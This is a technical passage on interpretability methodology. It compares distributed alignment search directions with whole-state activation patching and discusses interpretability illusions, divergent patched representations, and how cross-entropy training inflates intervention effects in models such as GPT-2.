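Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input. The network multiplies its input x by (1, 0, 1), so its hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because its value is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output.

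Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The misleading direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, the sum of the first two units scaled to length one.

| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The misleading patch leaves the third unit at 1 but still produces the source's output because it raises the dormant unit from 0 to 2. The network is linear, so the approximation (w·d)(d·Δ) gives the exact change in output. Here Δ is (4, 0, 4), so d·Δ is 4/√2. The output changes at the rate w·d = 2/√2 along d, so the patch changes it by 4. Whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ, which is also 4.

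The two effects are equal because the dormant unit's weight of 2 makes up for the half lost by splitting d between two units. Comparing the effects would therefore not expose the misleading direction in this network. With a weight of 3, the misleading patch would change the output by 6, while whole-state patching would still change it by 4.

The patch is most effective when d is split evenly between the disconnected and dormant directions. If d lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the patch moves the state along the dormant direction in proportion to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

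### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the task that Sutter and colleagues gave to Pythia. The correct continuation of "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds this answer. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name to the output.

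The signal travels through the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Layer 8 contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that adds its output to this sum. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the null space of the MLP's output weights and contain many candidates for a disconnected direction.

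The source sentence swaps the two names in the first clause. Its correct answer is still "Mary", so an intervention that copied the source's answer would not change the output. Copying the position signal should instead make the model say "John". Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the MLP's neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger reduction makes the repeated name more likely than the correct one.

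| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Share of answers that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the MLP direction closes nearly half the gap, although copying the whole MLP slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. Most of the effect disappears when the patch uses only the part of the direction that can affect the output. The remaining part, which lies in the null space, has no effect by itself, but it separates the two name orders much better than the first part does. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even split the theory predicts.

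Because one dimension might be too few to capture how the MLP represents position, Makelov and colleagues also trained 100-dimensional subspaces. Patching the MLP subspace reduced the logit difference by 62%. When they split each of its basis vectors into its null-space part and the rest, then patched the 200 dimensions that these parts span, the reduction fell to 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the effect little, from 190% to 200%.

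They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's. They kept the real MLP running and added to its output only the change that the patch produced in the random MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction did. The effect therefore depends less on what this MLP has learned than on its position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it.

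### Generalising without being the network's mechanism

Memorisation cannot explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not occur in training. A pair lookup or a push between particular names would fail on them. The direction works on new sentences because its disconnected part responds to the order of the names, and its dormant part writes a signal that the name movers can use for any pair of names.

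An answer–foil push has the same geometry as a hidden pathway but is tied to particular tokens. A hidden pathway can feed into a later stage of the network's own algorithm, and may then generalise perfectly to new prompts and new answers. The learned direction captures real structure in the inputs and the later layers, but it would be wrong to infer that the network connects the two at this site.

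Makelov and colleagues tested for memorisation separately, by training DAS on sentences with only two names and one template. The intervention's effect was much larger on the training sentences than on new ones, so DAS can overfit in this way. But in layers where DAS found no direction that generalised, the effect stayed small even on the training data. Hidden pathways may therefore be the greater risk when the training set is large and varied.

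### How they validate the residual-stream direction

A larger effect than whole-state patching cannot be the reason for rejecting the MLP direction, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has one too, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out. Makelov and colleagues accept it because of several further checks:

- Its effect hardly depends on anything that the name movers ignore. The three main name movers read 192 of the 768 dimensions at this site, and 91% of the direction's length lies in those dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction.
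- It resembles a direction found without DAS. They calculated which change to the residual stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.78, whereas random directions would give about 0.03. Patching along the calculated direction reduces the logit difference by 111.5%.
- The expected heads write to it. Of all the attention heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders.

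They also examined ordinary web text in which the state was unusually high or low along this direction. These checks take more work than computing a single patching score, and some rely on an existing analysis of the circuit, which researchers don't have for most tasks.

The paper recommends running DAS at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream, and validating directions by more than their effect on the output. All updates at the last position pass through the residual stream there, so an earlier component cannot send the signal around the patched site, as it can when the site is an MLP. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also selects subspaces whose contents depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those with a large patching effect, and argues that this avoids the illusion.

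A bottleneck reduces the risk but does not remove it. The toy network's three hidden units are a complete bottleneck, because everything that reaches the output passes through them, yet the misleading direction still exists there. The residual stream in GPT-2 is safer for the further reason that no fully disconnected direction is available. Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that all later components ignore.

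### The reply: are these illusions at all?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition would also rule out explanations that everybody wants to keep, and that the examples found in practice result from choices in training and evaluation.

Their first argument uses the toy network again, where Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the faithful direction. This direction is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching with the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The effect of the patch falls by 80%, so the faithful direction counts as an illusion by this test.

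The result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one before patching. Makelov and colleagues rescale it in their GPT-2 experiments. Wu and colleagues do not, and they expect that rescaling would make the drop even larger, but in this network it removes the drop. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so what remains of either direction must point that way, and patching along a unit vector in that direction gives the full effect.

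| Direction | Change in output | Part that the output reads, original length | Same part, rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Misleading, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |

Neither version singles out the third unit. With rescaling, the two directions tie, and without it, the misleading one keeps more of its effect. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test alone can't separate faithful directions from illusory ones, although their calculation does not apply to the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it.

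The problem arises because the toy network has no preferred set of axes. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that after a suitable rotation, (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the direction that carries the input to the output, and the third unit becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −4, so we can describe the first two units either as an inactive pathway or as two active signals that cancel.

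The MLP in GPT-2 can be described in the same two ways. Makelov and colleagues prefer the inactive pathway description because strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common. They argue that nearly every MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it should contain a misleading direction, and that it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the task. A rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would also have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though these parts of a transformer appear to do different jobs.

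Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but regard them as facts about the geometry of representations. They would treat a well-supported example as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The random-weight experiment makes this hard to accept for layer 8, because training did not shape the random MLP. The direction shows what the later heads would respond to, but it doesn't identify a variable that the MLP uses when the network runs normally, which is what researchers usually want from DAS.

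### Scores and training pairs

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the fractional measure can look large when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half, but the model's choice stays the same.

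Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. The example in the reply is also more extreme than the experiment. GPT-2's average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Requiring a high interchange intervention accuracy would have excluded the MLP direction, but its effect could appear substantial in a study that scores interventions by the log odds ratio, as CausalGym does.

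The criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts and evaluated it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction matches a trivial causal model that always returns the source's answer, and that it probably fails on every other fact. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS with proper training and test sets, though the experiment on names does not have this flaw.

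The fact experiment is more informative about model editing. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction corresponds to a small, rank-one change to the MLP's output weights, and that established rank-one edits resemble such patches in a range of layers. This could explain why other researchers found that editing a fact works even in layers that do not seem to store it.

The two groups disagree less about where the name-position signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the residual-stream direction in layer 8 had an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%, and the MLP direction had 4%. The signal was mostly absent before layer 8 (11%) and appeared in the output of layer 8's attention heads (48%). Both groups conclude that DAS can find a meaningful direction in the residual stream and that the MLP contributes little. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply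 and the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### States that the network never produces

Any patch that activates a dormant direction must create a state unlike those the network normally produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine how often interventions create such states and when this matters.

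Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem for every choice of states and coordinates.

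To measure divergence in practice, they use the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one cloud would have to travel to turn it into another. They compare patched states with the natural states that they should imitate, and compare natural states with each other as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods tested: adding a difference of means, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features), and Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task. They also report other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state and an estimate of how densely natural states occur around the patched one.

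Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore the change to the state. It can also be harmless if they use the changed variable. For example, if they respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, replacing a value of 4 with 1 does not change their output, even if the new value has never occurred together with the rest of the state.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how divergence can be harmful. The network's score is the sum of three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a positive score means class A. The researchers add the difference between the class means to two states from class B.

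| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state of class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second state of class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either state of class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class to A. The first does so through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state, so the output matches the hypothesis even though the patch uses a pathway the network normally does not. In an extended version of the network, the same patch can produce a third class when a separate context signal is between 0.75 and 1, a range in which the network would not naturally choose that class. An intervention that looks successful in the tested contexts may therefore cause unexpected behaviour in others.

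Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that it came from the divergence. But in this network, the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, which scores 0, so the second patch also loses its effect, even though it works through a unit that class A does use. Losing the effect after this projection therefore doesn't prove that a patch worked through a hidden pathway.

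### Measuring and reducing the divergence

Researchers sometimes check that their interventions keep the model's internal states within the normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long, which is similar to the variation between natural states. This makes general disruption of the model an unlikely explanation for the effects. The check is less useful for ruling out hidden pathways because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, a learned interchange can activate one while keeping states at their natural scale.

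Choosing the patch that lands closer to natural states can even select the misleading direction. In the toy network, copying the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 away from the nearest natural state. The misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 away.

Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence during training by adding a counterfactual latent loss to the DAS objective. This loss pulls each patched state towards natural states that have the variable values the patch should produce. In the toy network, it would favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching along this direction turns the base state into exactly (5, 0, 5). At a site such as the MLP in layer 8, the loss should weaken the misleading effect, because copying a complete natural state has almost no effect there.

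On the Alpaca task, a small weight on the new term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues used a modified version of the loss alone and applied it only to the dimensions that hold the variables. The distance along those dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. When they trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing, the new loss did better than the usual DAS loss. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the classes left out of training.

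The synthetic result does not show that lower divergence would improve transfer in a language model. An average of several natural states can also be a poor target, since the network may process the average differently from each of them, as in the three-unit example. In the Alpaca experiment, Grant and colleagues avoided this problem by generating one matching input for each intervention.

They also say that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for identifying the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) similarly criticises the loss for shrinking divergence overall without targeting its harmful part. That study modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the researchers know which interventions are harmful and can score methods for detecting them. In an ordinary model, researchers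 don't know this in advance and have to compare a direction's effect with that of the whole state at the same site.

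## Changing the training objective

A direction trained by DAS can have a larger effect than copying the whole state at the same site. Even directions that pass several other checks, such as the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, can do this. One possible cause is the training objective, the quantity that gradient descent lowers as it adjusts the direction. To test this, researchers can retrain DAS with a different objective while keeping the network, training pairs, site, rank, random starting direction and batch order the same, so that any change in the effect is due to the objective.

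Both runs have the same number of free parameters and the same pairs to memorise, so memorisation capacity alone cannot explain a difference between them.

### What each objective rewards

Tanyel and Ayvaz classify objectives by what they require of the intervention's effect.

- **Effect-seeking objectives** keep improving as the effect grows. Cross-entropy is the usual example, and another is the logit difference, the answer's logit minus the foil's.
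- **Target-aimed objectives** are best at a chosen effect and get worse on either side of it. An example is the squared difference between the effect on each pair and that pair's total effect T.
- **Representation-only objectives** ignore the effect. They include the difference of means, linear probes and principal component analysis.

The more common division into supervised and unsupervised methods groups probes with DAS because both use labels, but only DAS's training objective favours directions with a larger effect.

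Most DAS studies use cross-entropy. Arora and colleagues use it for single directions, and Juan and colleagues, whose answers can have several digits, sum it over all the answer's tokens.

Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed a different loss in CDAS, a method for steering models. CDAS keeps the DAS patch but trains it to reproduce the network's whole next-token distribution on the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the loss as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Bao and colleagues argue that maximising the answer's probability makes steering prone to overfitting. Muratore and Mathis similarly train a subspace on the network's own probabilities for the four answer positions.

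An example with made-up numbers shows how the losses differ. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.05 and "is" 0.80 on the base sentence, and gives them 0.60 and 0.10 on the source. The total effect T is then 4.56. One patch reproduces the source run exactly, and another goes further.

| | Patch that reproduces the source run | Patch that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "are" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
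| Probability of "is" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Effect on the log odds | 4.56 | 7.27 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Squared error to T | 0 | 7.33 |
| Divergence from the source run, counting all other words as one | 0 | 0.07 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the second patch, although the network never favours "are" this strongly on the source sentence. The other two losses are lower for the first patch. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the answer is certain, so in practice it keeps falling as the patch's effect grows beyond T.

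### An early comparison on film reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared DAS with directions fitted to states alone. Their prompts are short film reviews whose adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative, followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". They trained DAS on the logit difference and measured how much of the natural difference between positive and negative reviews each direction carried over. The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b at each method's best layer.

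| Direction | Template reviews with new adjectives | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 35.9% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression probe | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| k-means clustering | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 62.7% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% |

DAS has the largest effect on both kinds of review. Adding dimensions hardly changes its effect on the templates and reduces its effect on real reviews. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the experiment and got a one-dimensional score of 114.7% on the templates, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because this interval includes 100%, the evidence that DAS exceeds 100% is weaker than the evidence that it has a larger effect than the other methods.

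The directions were fairly similar. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with both the difference of means and the probe. Tigges and colleagues took such similarities as a sign that all the methods approximate one underlying direction. If so, DAS may have a larger effect because it approximates that direction best, or because its objective rewards a larger effect and has moved it away from that direction. This comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the methods differ in more than their objective.

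### One matrix for the effects of all directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory predicts how far an objective can increase the effect. The theory starts from the first-order effect of a patch on a single pair, (w·d)(d·Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two states and w is the gradient of the log odds. They evaluate the gradient halfway between the two states, which makes the approximation more accurate.

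The product can be rewritten as dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d. Here wΔᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th coordinate of w times the j-th coordinate of Δ. Since d is the same for every pair, we can average these matrices first and then apply d to the result. Swapping the rows and columns of the average does not change the effect of any d, so we can also replace it by its symmetric part:

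M = ½ (mean of wΔᵀ + mean of Δwᵀ).

The mean effect of patching along d is then dᵀMd. It depends on the network and the inputs only through M, which researchers can compute before training anything.

The mean effect of copying the whole state is the average of w·Δ, which equals the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries). If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their separate effects always add up to this trace. A single direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the remaining directions' effects sum to a negative number. This can happen whether or not the direction isolates the hypothesised variable.

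The maximum of dᵀMd is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of M, and it is reached when d is the corresponding eigenvector. An objective that always improves with the mean effect will therefore select this eigenvector. If an objective only sets a target for the mean effect, and the target lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, any direction with dᵀMd equal to the target satisfies it.

### A two-dimensional example

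Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with two coordinates. The hypothesised variable lies along the first, so the input changes the state by Δ = (1, 0). The output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Then M = [[1, ½], [½, 0]], which has trace 1 and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| What the patch copies | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the variable, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
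| Component along the top eigenvector, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Component along the other eigenvector, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

The direction of the variable has the same effect as the whole state. The top eigenvector lies halfway between Δ and w, and its effect is 21% larger. As in the earlier four-dimensional example, the extra effect comes from moving a coordinate that the input does not change, which here is the second coordinate.

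The earlier two-dimensional example has the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion. Its output depends only on the second coordinate, so its entire effect of ½ is excess. Here the excess is smaller because the output also depends on the coordinate that carries the variable. The same geometry can therefore create an effect or exaggerate one the network already has.

### How the excess depends on one angle

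If all pairs have the same two possible answers, the gradients at the readout have almost the same direction, because the output layer always compares the same two tokens. They differ slightly only because of the final normalisation before the output layer. We can then describe the pairs by two vectors, this shared gradient w and the average change of state m. When computing m, we flip the sign of reversed pairs so that they don't cancel the others.

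Let θ be the angle between w and m. The effect of the whole state is w·m, or |w||m| cos θ. The largest effect of a single direction is ½|w||m|(1 + cos θ), which a direction halfway between w and m achieves. Dividing the second by the first gives

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

| Angle θ | Largest effect as a multiple of the whole state's |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
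| 60° | 1.50 |
| 73.1° | 2.22 |
| 79.7° | 3.30 |
| 83.2° | 4.72 |

An angle of 45° gives the two-dimensional example again. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured larger angles in real models, with a median of 79.7° on tasks with two answers and the middle half of the cases between 73.1° and 83.2°. At the median angle, the best direction should have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. It would still have a cosine similarity of 0.77 with m, so two fairly similar directions can have very different effects.

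To first order, patching along m alone or w alone has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, and only directions between the two have a larger effect. A difference of means should therefore not inflate the effect when the pairs change the state along one common direction, because it then points along m. Patching along w had a median measured effect of 1.000 T, which supports the prediction for w.

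### Four objectives at the readout

To test the theory, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout with four objectives: cross-entropy, squared error to each pair's T, the CDAS loss and the mean effect. They used the same three random starting directions and the same batches for each objective. They chose the readout because copying the whole state there gives exactly T, so they knew the reference value without estimating it.

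The experiments used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks include all 29 from CausalGym, sentiment templates, indirect object identification and questions from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, people and objects. Each task in each model counts as one case, and 1,168 cases had enough test pairs and a total effect clearly above zero.

They also used the training pairs in each case to search for the direction with the largest effect, then measured that effect on the test pairs. In 1,124 cases, this maximum was clearly above T, so an objective that rewards a larger effect could exceed T. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of these cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 T, depending on the model.

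Training with the squared error, by contrast, ended a median of 3.0% from T, with three quarters of cases within 7.2%. The CDAS loss gave per-model medians of 0.91 to 1.06 T. Changing only the loss thus removed most of the excess.

| Source of the tasks | Cases | Cross-entropy, median effect | Squared error, median distance from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | 404 | 2.79 T | 2.4% |
| Number agreement with only the number changed | 84 | 1.56 T | 1.1% |
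| Constructions from Kumon and Yanaka | 210 | 1.61 T | 4.0% |
| Sentiment templates | 118 | 3.35 T | 8.4% |
| Real film reviews | 28 | 3.78 T | 2.5% |
| RAVEL | 270 | 2.35 T | 3.7% |
| Indirect objects, two names | 13 | 1.80 T | 0.5% |
| Indirect objects, twenty names | 13 | 0.16 T | 83.1% |

The table leaves out a second version of the indirect-object tasks with similar results.

These results come from one pass through the training pairs, so unfinished training could explain them. After ten passes, cross-entropy was above T in 1,102 of the 1,124 cases, the squared error's median distance from T had fallen to 2.4%, and the CDAS medians were 0.95 to 1.08 T. On the sentiment templates, which have fewer training pairs, the squared error's distance from T fell from 8.4% to 4.4%.

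The choice of loss also affects accuracy. With cross-entropy, the patched model preferred the answer to the foil on a median of 96% to 100% of test pairs, depending on the model, compared with 86% to 94% with squared error. Researchers who chose their objective by accuracy would therefore tend to choose cross-entropy, which inflates the effect.

### Where cross-entropy falls short

Of the 28 cases in which cross-entropy did not exceed T despite having room, 27 come from the negative-polarity tasks in which the base sentence always calls for "ever". The models give this word a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Cross-entropy doesn't use the log odds directly, and its gradient with respect to the logit of the foil, here "ever", equals the foil's probability, so training does little to make the word even less likely.

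Lowering the logit of "ever" would, however, greatly increase the log odds. It accounts for 79% to 95% of the largest possible effect on these tasks, but the directions trained with cross-entropy mostly leave it out. When Tanyel and Ayvaz included each pair in both orders, the trained direction lowered this logit almost as much as the maximum-effect direction did. Training with cross-entropy therefore only approximately maximises the effect, and the approximation is poor when the foil is already very unlikely.

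The indirect-object task with twenty names fails for another reason. Each pair of names has its own gradient, so no single direction works for all of them. If two pairs have gradients at right angles, and each pair's Δ equals its gradient and has length one, a direction halfway between them has an effect of ½ on each pair, while the whole state has an effect of 1. No single direction can do better on average. With 16 or more dimensions, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T on this task in every case, and its effects at rank 16 were between 1.13 and 1.60 T. A score below T at rank one therefore does not rule out inflation at higher ranks.

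### How well the theory predicts the results

In two-answer tasks, the angle measured on the training pairs predicted the maximum effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. The directions trained with cross-entropy were also close to the top eigenvector of M, with median cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.98. They reached a median of 76% to 97% of the maximum effect, so the measured medians are lower than the 3.3 T predicted from the median angle.

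These predictions leave out Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a function that limits their size. The first-order approximation is less accurate for this model, and the angle's typical error rises to 28%. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the function and found that it accounted for most of the difference from other models. They decided to treat Gemma-2 separately only after seeing its results.

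They also ruled out interference from the change of noun as the reason DAS exceeds the whole state. CausalGym's number-agreement pairs can change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". If the change of noun pushed the output back towards the foil, it would reduce the effect of copying the whole state, and DAS might exceed that effect by leaving the noun out. But changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 T on average. On new pairs in which only the number changed, cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as on the original pairs. The new pairs can't separate number from the form of the plural, such as its -s ending.

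### Why the excess survives on new pairs

Memorising the training pairs probably doesn't explain this excess. A tilt towards the shared gradient w affects every entity in the same way, so we should expect its effect to persist in a held-out test.

Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed this on several kinds of held-out data. For indirect objects, they trained on ten templates and tested on five others, and cross-entropy exceeded T in all 13 cases with two names. Among cases with room above T, it exceeded T in 223 of 224 on RAVEL prompts kept out of training, and in 172 of 196 on a split of Kumon and Yanaka's data whose training and test sets shared no text.

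These tests make lookups and reliance on one template unlikely, but the two-name and RAVEL tasks keep the same pair of answers throughout, so an answer–foil push would also pass them. A direction between m and w has the geometry of such a push, since m separates the two classes of input and w points from the foil to the answer. The excess is therefore not memorisation of individual pairs, but it can depend on which two tokens the training contrasted. Unlike in a pure push, the network's own change of state already moves the output towards the answer, and training exaggerates that movement.

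The excess often disappears when the construction changes. On Kumon and Yanaka's test set of different constructions, directions fitted to the training pairs had room above T in only 97 of 210 cases. Cross-entropy exceeded T in 90 of those 97, and its median effect over all 210 cases was 0.45 T. When the researchers trained on film reviews and tested on other sentiment templates, the fitted directions had room above T in 60 of 121 cases. Cross-entropy exceeded T in 54 of those 60, and its median effect over all 121 cases was 0.83 T.

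This may happen because the new construction changes the state along a different direction, or because its answers have a different gradient, as when "happy" and "sad" replace "great" and "terrible". In either case, the old direction would no longer lie between the relevant state change and gradient. A median of 0.45 T also means that much of the useful effect disappeared along with the excess, so a score near or below T on unfamiliar data doesn't show that only the excess has gone.

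The excess also grows with model size. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS as a multiple of T grew by a median of 16% to 29% per task from the smallest of three models to the largest. Wu and colleagues suspected that larger models would be more prone to accidental structures that DAS could exploit. But λ₁, which involves no training, also grew. In Pythia, for example, its median rose from 3.40 T to 4.00 T. Larger models may therefore show larger effects because a wider range of effects is possible, even if the direction memorises no more than it does in smaller models.

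### Reaching T without finding the variable

Many directions can produce the target effect T, so a direction trained with squared error may reach T without being the variable's direction. In the two-dimensional example with w = (1, 1), patching along the variable's direction, (1, 0), has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the direction of w, (0.707, 0.707). Both have zero squared error. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network also has exactly the total effect, so its squared error would be zero too.

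Training with a squared error on each pair's own target can also miss the mean, T, even when T is achievable. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two pairs that each have a total effect of 1. One available direction has effects of 2 and 0, which average 1, and another has effects of ½ and ½. The mean squared error is 1 for the first direction and ¼ for the second, so minimising it selects the second, even though its average effect is only half of T.

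CDAS has a similar limitation. If one direction can reproduce the source run on every pair, the CDAS loss is zero for that direction and the effect equals T. Otherwise, differences on other tokens in the vocabulary can pull the learned direction away from the variable. The CDAS medians were close to T, but individual cases at the readout ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T.

If cross-entropy and squared error still give similar effects at the readout, and the target lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, that would be evidence that the reported size doesn't depend much on the choice between them. The size is also limited by θ. If θ were 20°, even the best direction could exceed the whole state's effect by only about 3%. But both objectives use the same pairs and the same two answers, so training with either could find a direction that responds to the -s ending instead of the subject's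 number. Also comparing the cosine similarity of the two directions would show whether they match, but testing what they represent would still require new constructions and answers.

Disagreement does not prove that the cross-entropy direction is an artefact. The direction may contain the variable along with a component that exaggerates its effect. In that case, the exaggeration is a reason not to use the size of the effect as evidence, but the direction may still help locate the variable.

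The comparison also requires researchers to keep everything else the same, including how they choose which training result to keep. In one of their synthetic experiments, Grant and colleagues varied the weight of the loss that keeps patched states close to natural ones. For DAS, they kept the alignment with the best interchange intervention accuracy, but for the new loss they kept the alignment with the smallest distance from natural states. This is reasonable for finding each method's best result, but differences can then come from the selection rule as well as the loss. Their alignment maps were also not restricted to rotations, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's bounds for perpendicular parts do not directly apply.

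The account of inflation comes from a recent preprint and needs independent replication. The preprint checks its mathematical statements with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this does not verify its measurements on trained models, which cover only base models without instruction tuning. At the readout, researchers can reproduce the central comparison on their own data by training DAS once with cross-entropy and once with squared error to T. Inside the network, T is an unsuitable target at most sites because copying the whole state there usually has a smaller effect than T, and DAS trained to match T also exceeds the effect of that copy.

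## Comparing a learned effect with copying the whole state

At most sites in a network, researchers cannot calculate in advance how large an intervention's effect should be. They can instead compare it with G, the measured effect of patching in the whole state at the same site. If a trained direction has a larger effect than G, the difference is its excess, which copying the source's whole state does not produce.

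### A reference with nothing to train

Whole-state patching has no parameters to fit and does not use the answers, so it cannot memorise them. In the four-dimensional example with "dog" and "give", it had no effect on either pair, although a single direction could fit the arbitrary labels. Whole-state patching also keeps a dormant direction at its usual value, because the network itself produced the copied state.

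Control tasks and random networks provide a baseline for a whole task or network, while whole-state patching provides one for each site in the trained network. Whole-state patching can therefore show that a learned effect is reasonable at one word but inflated at the next.

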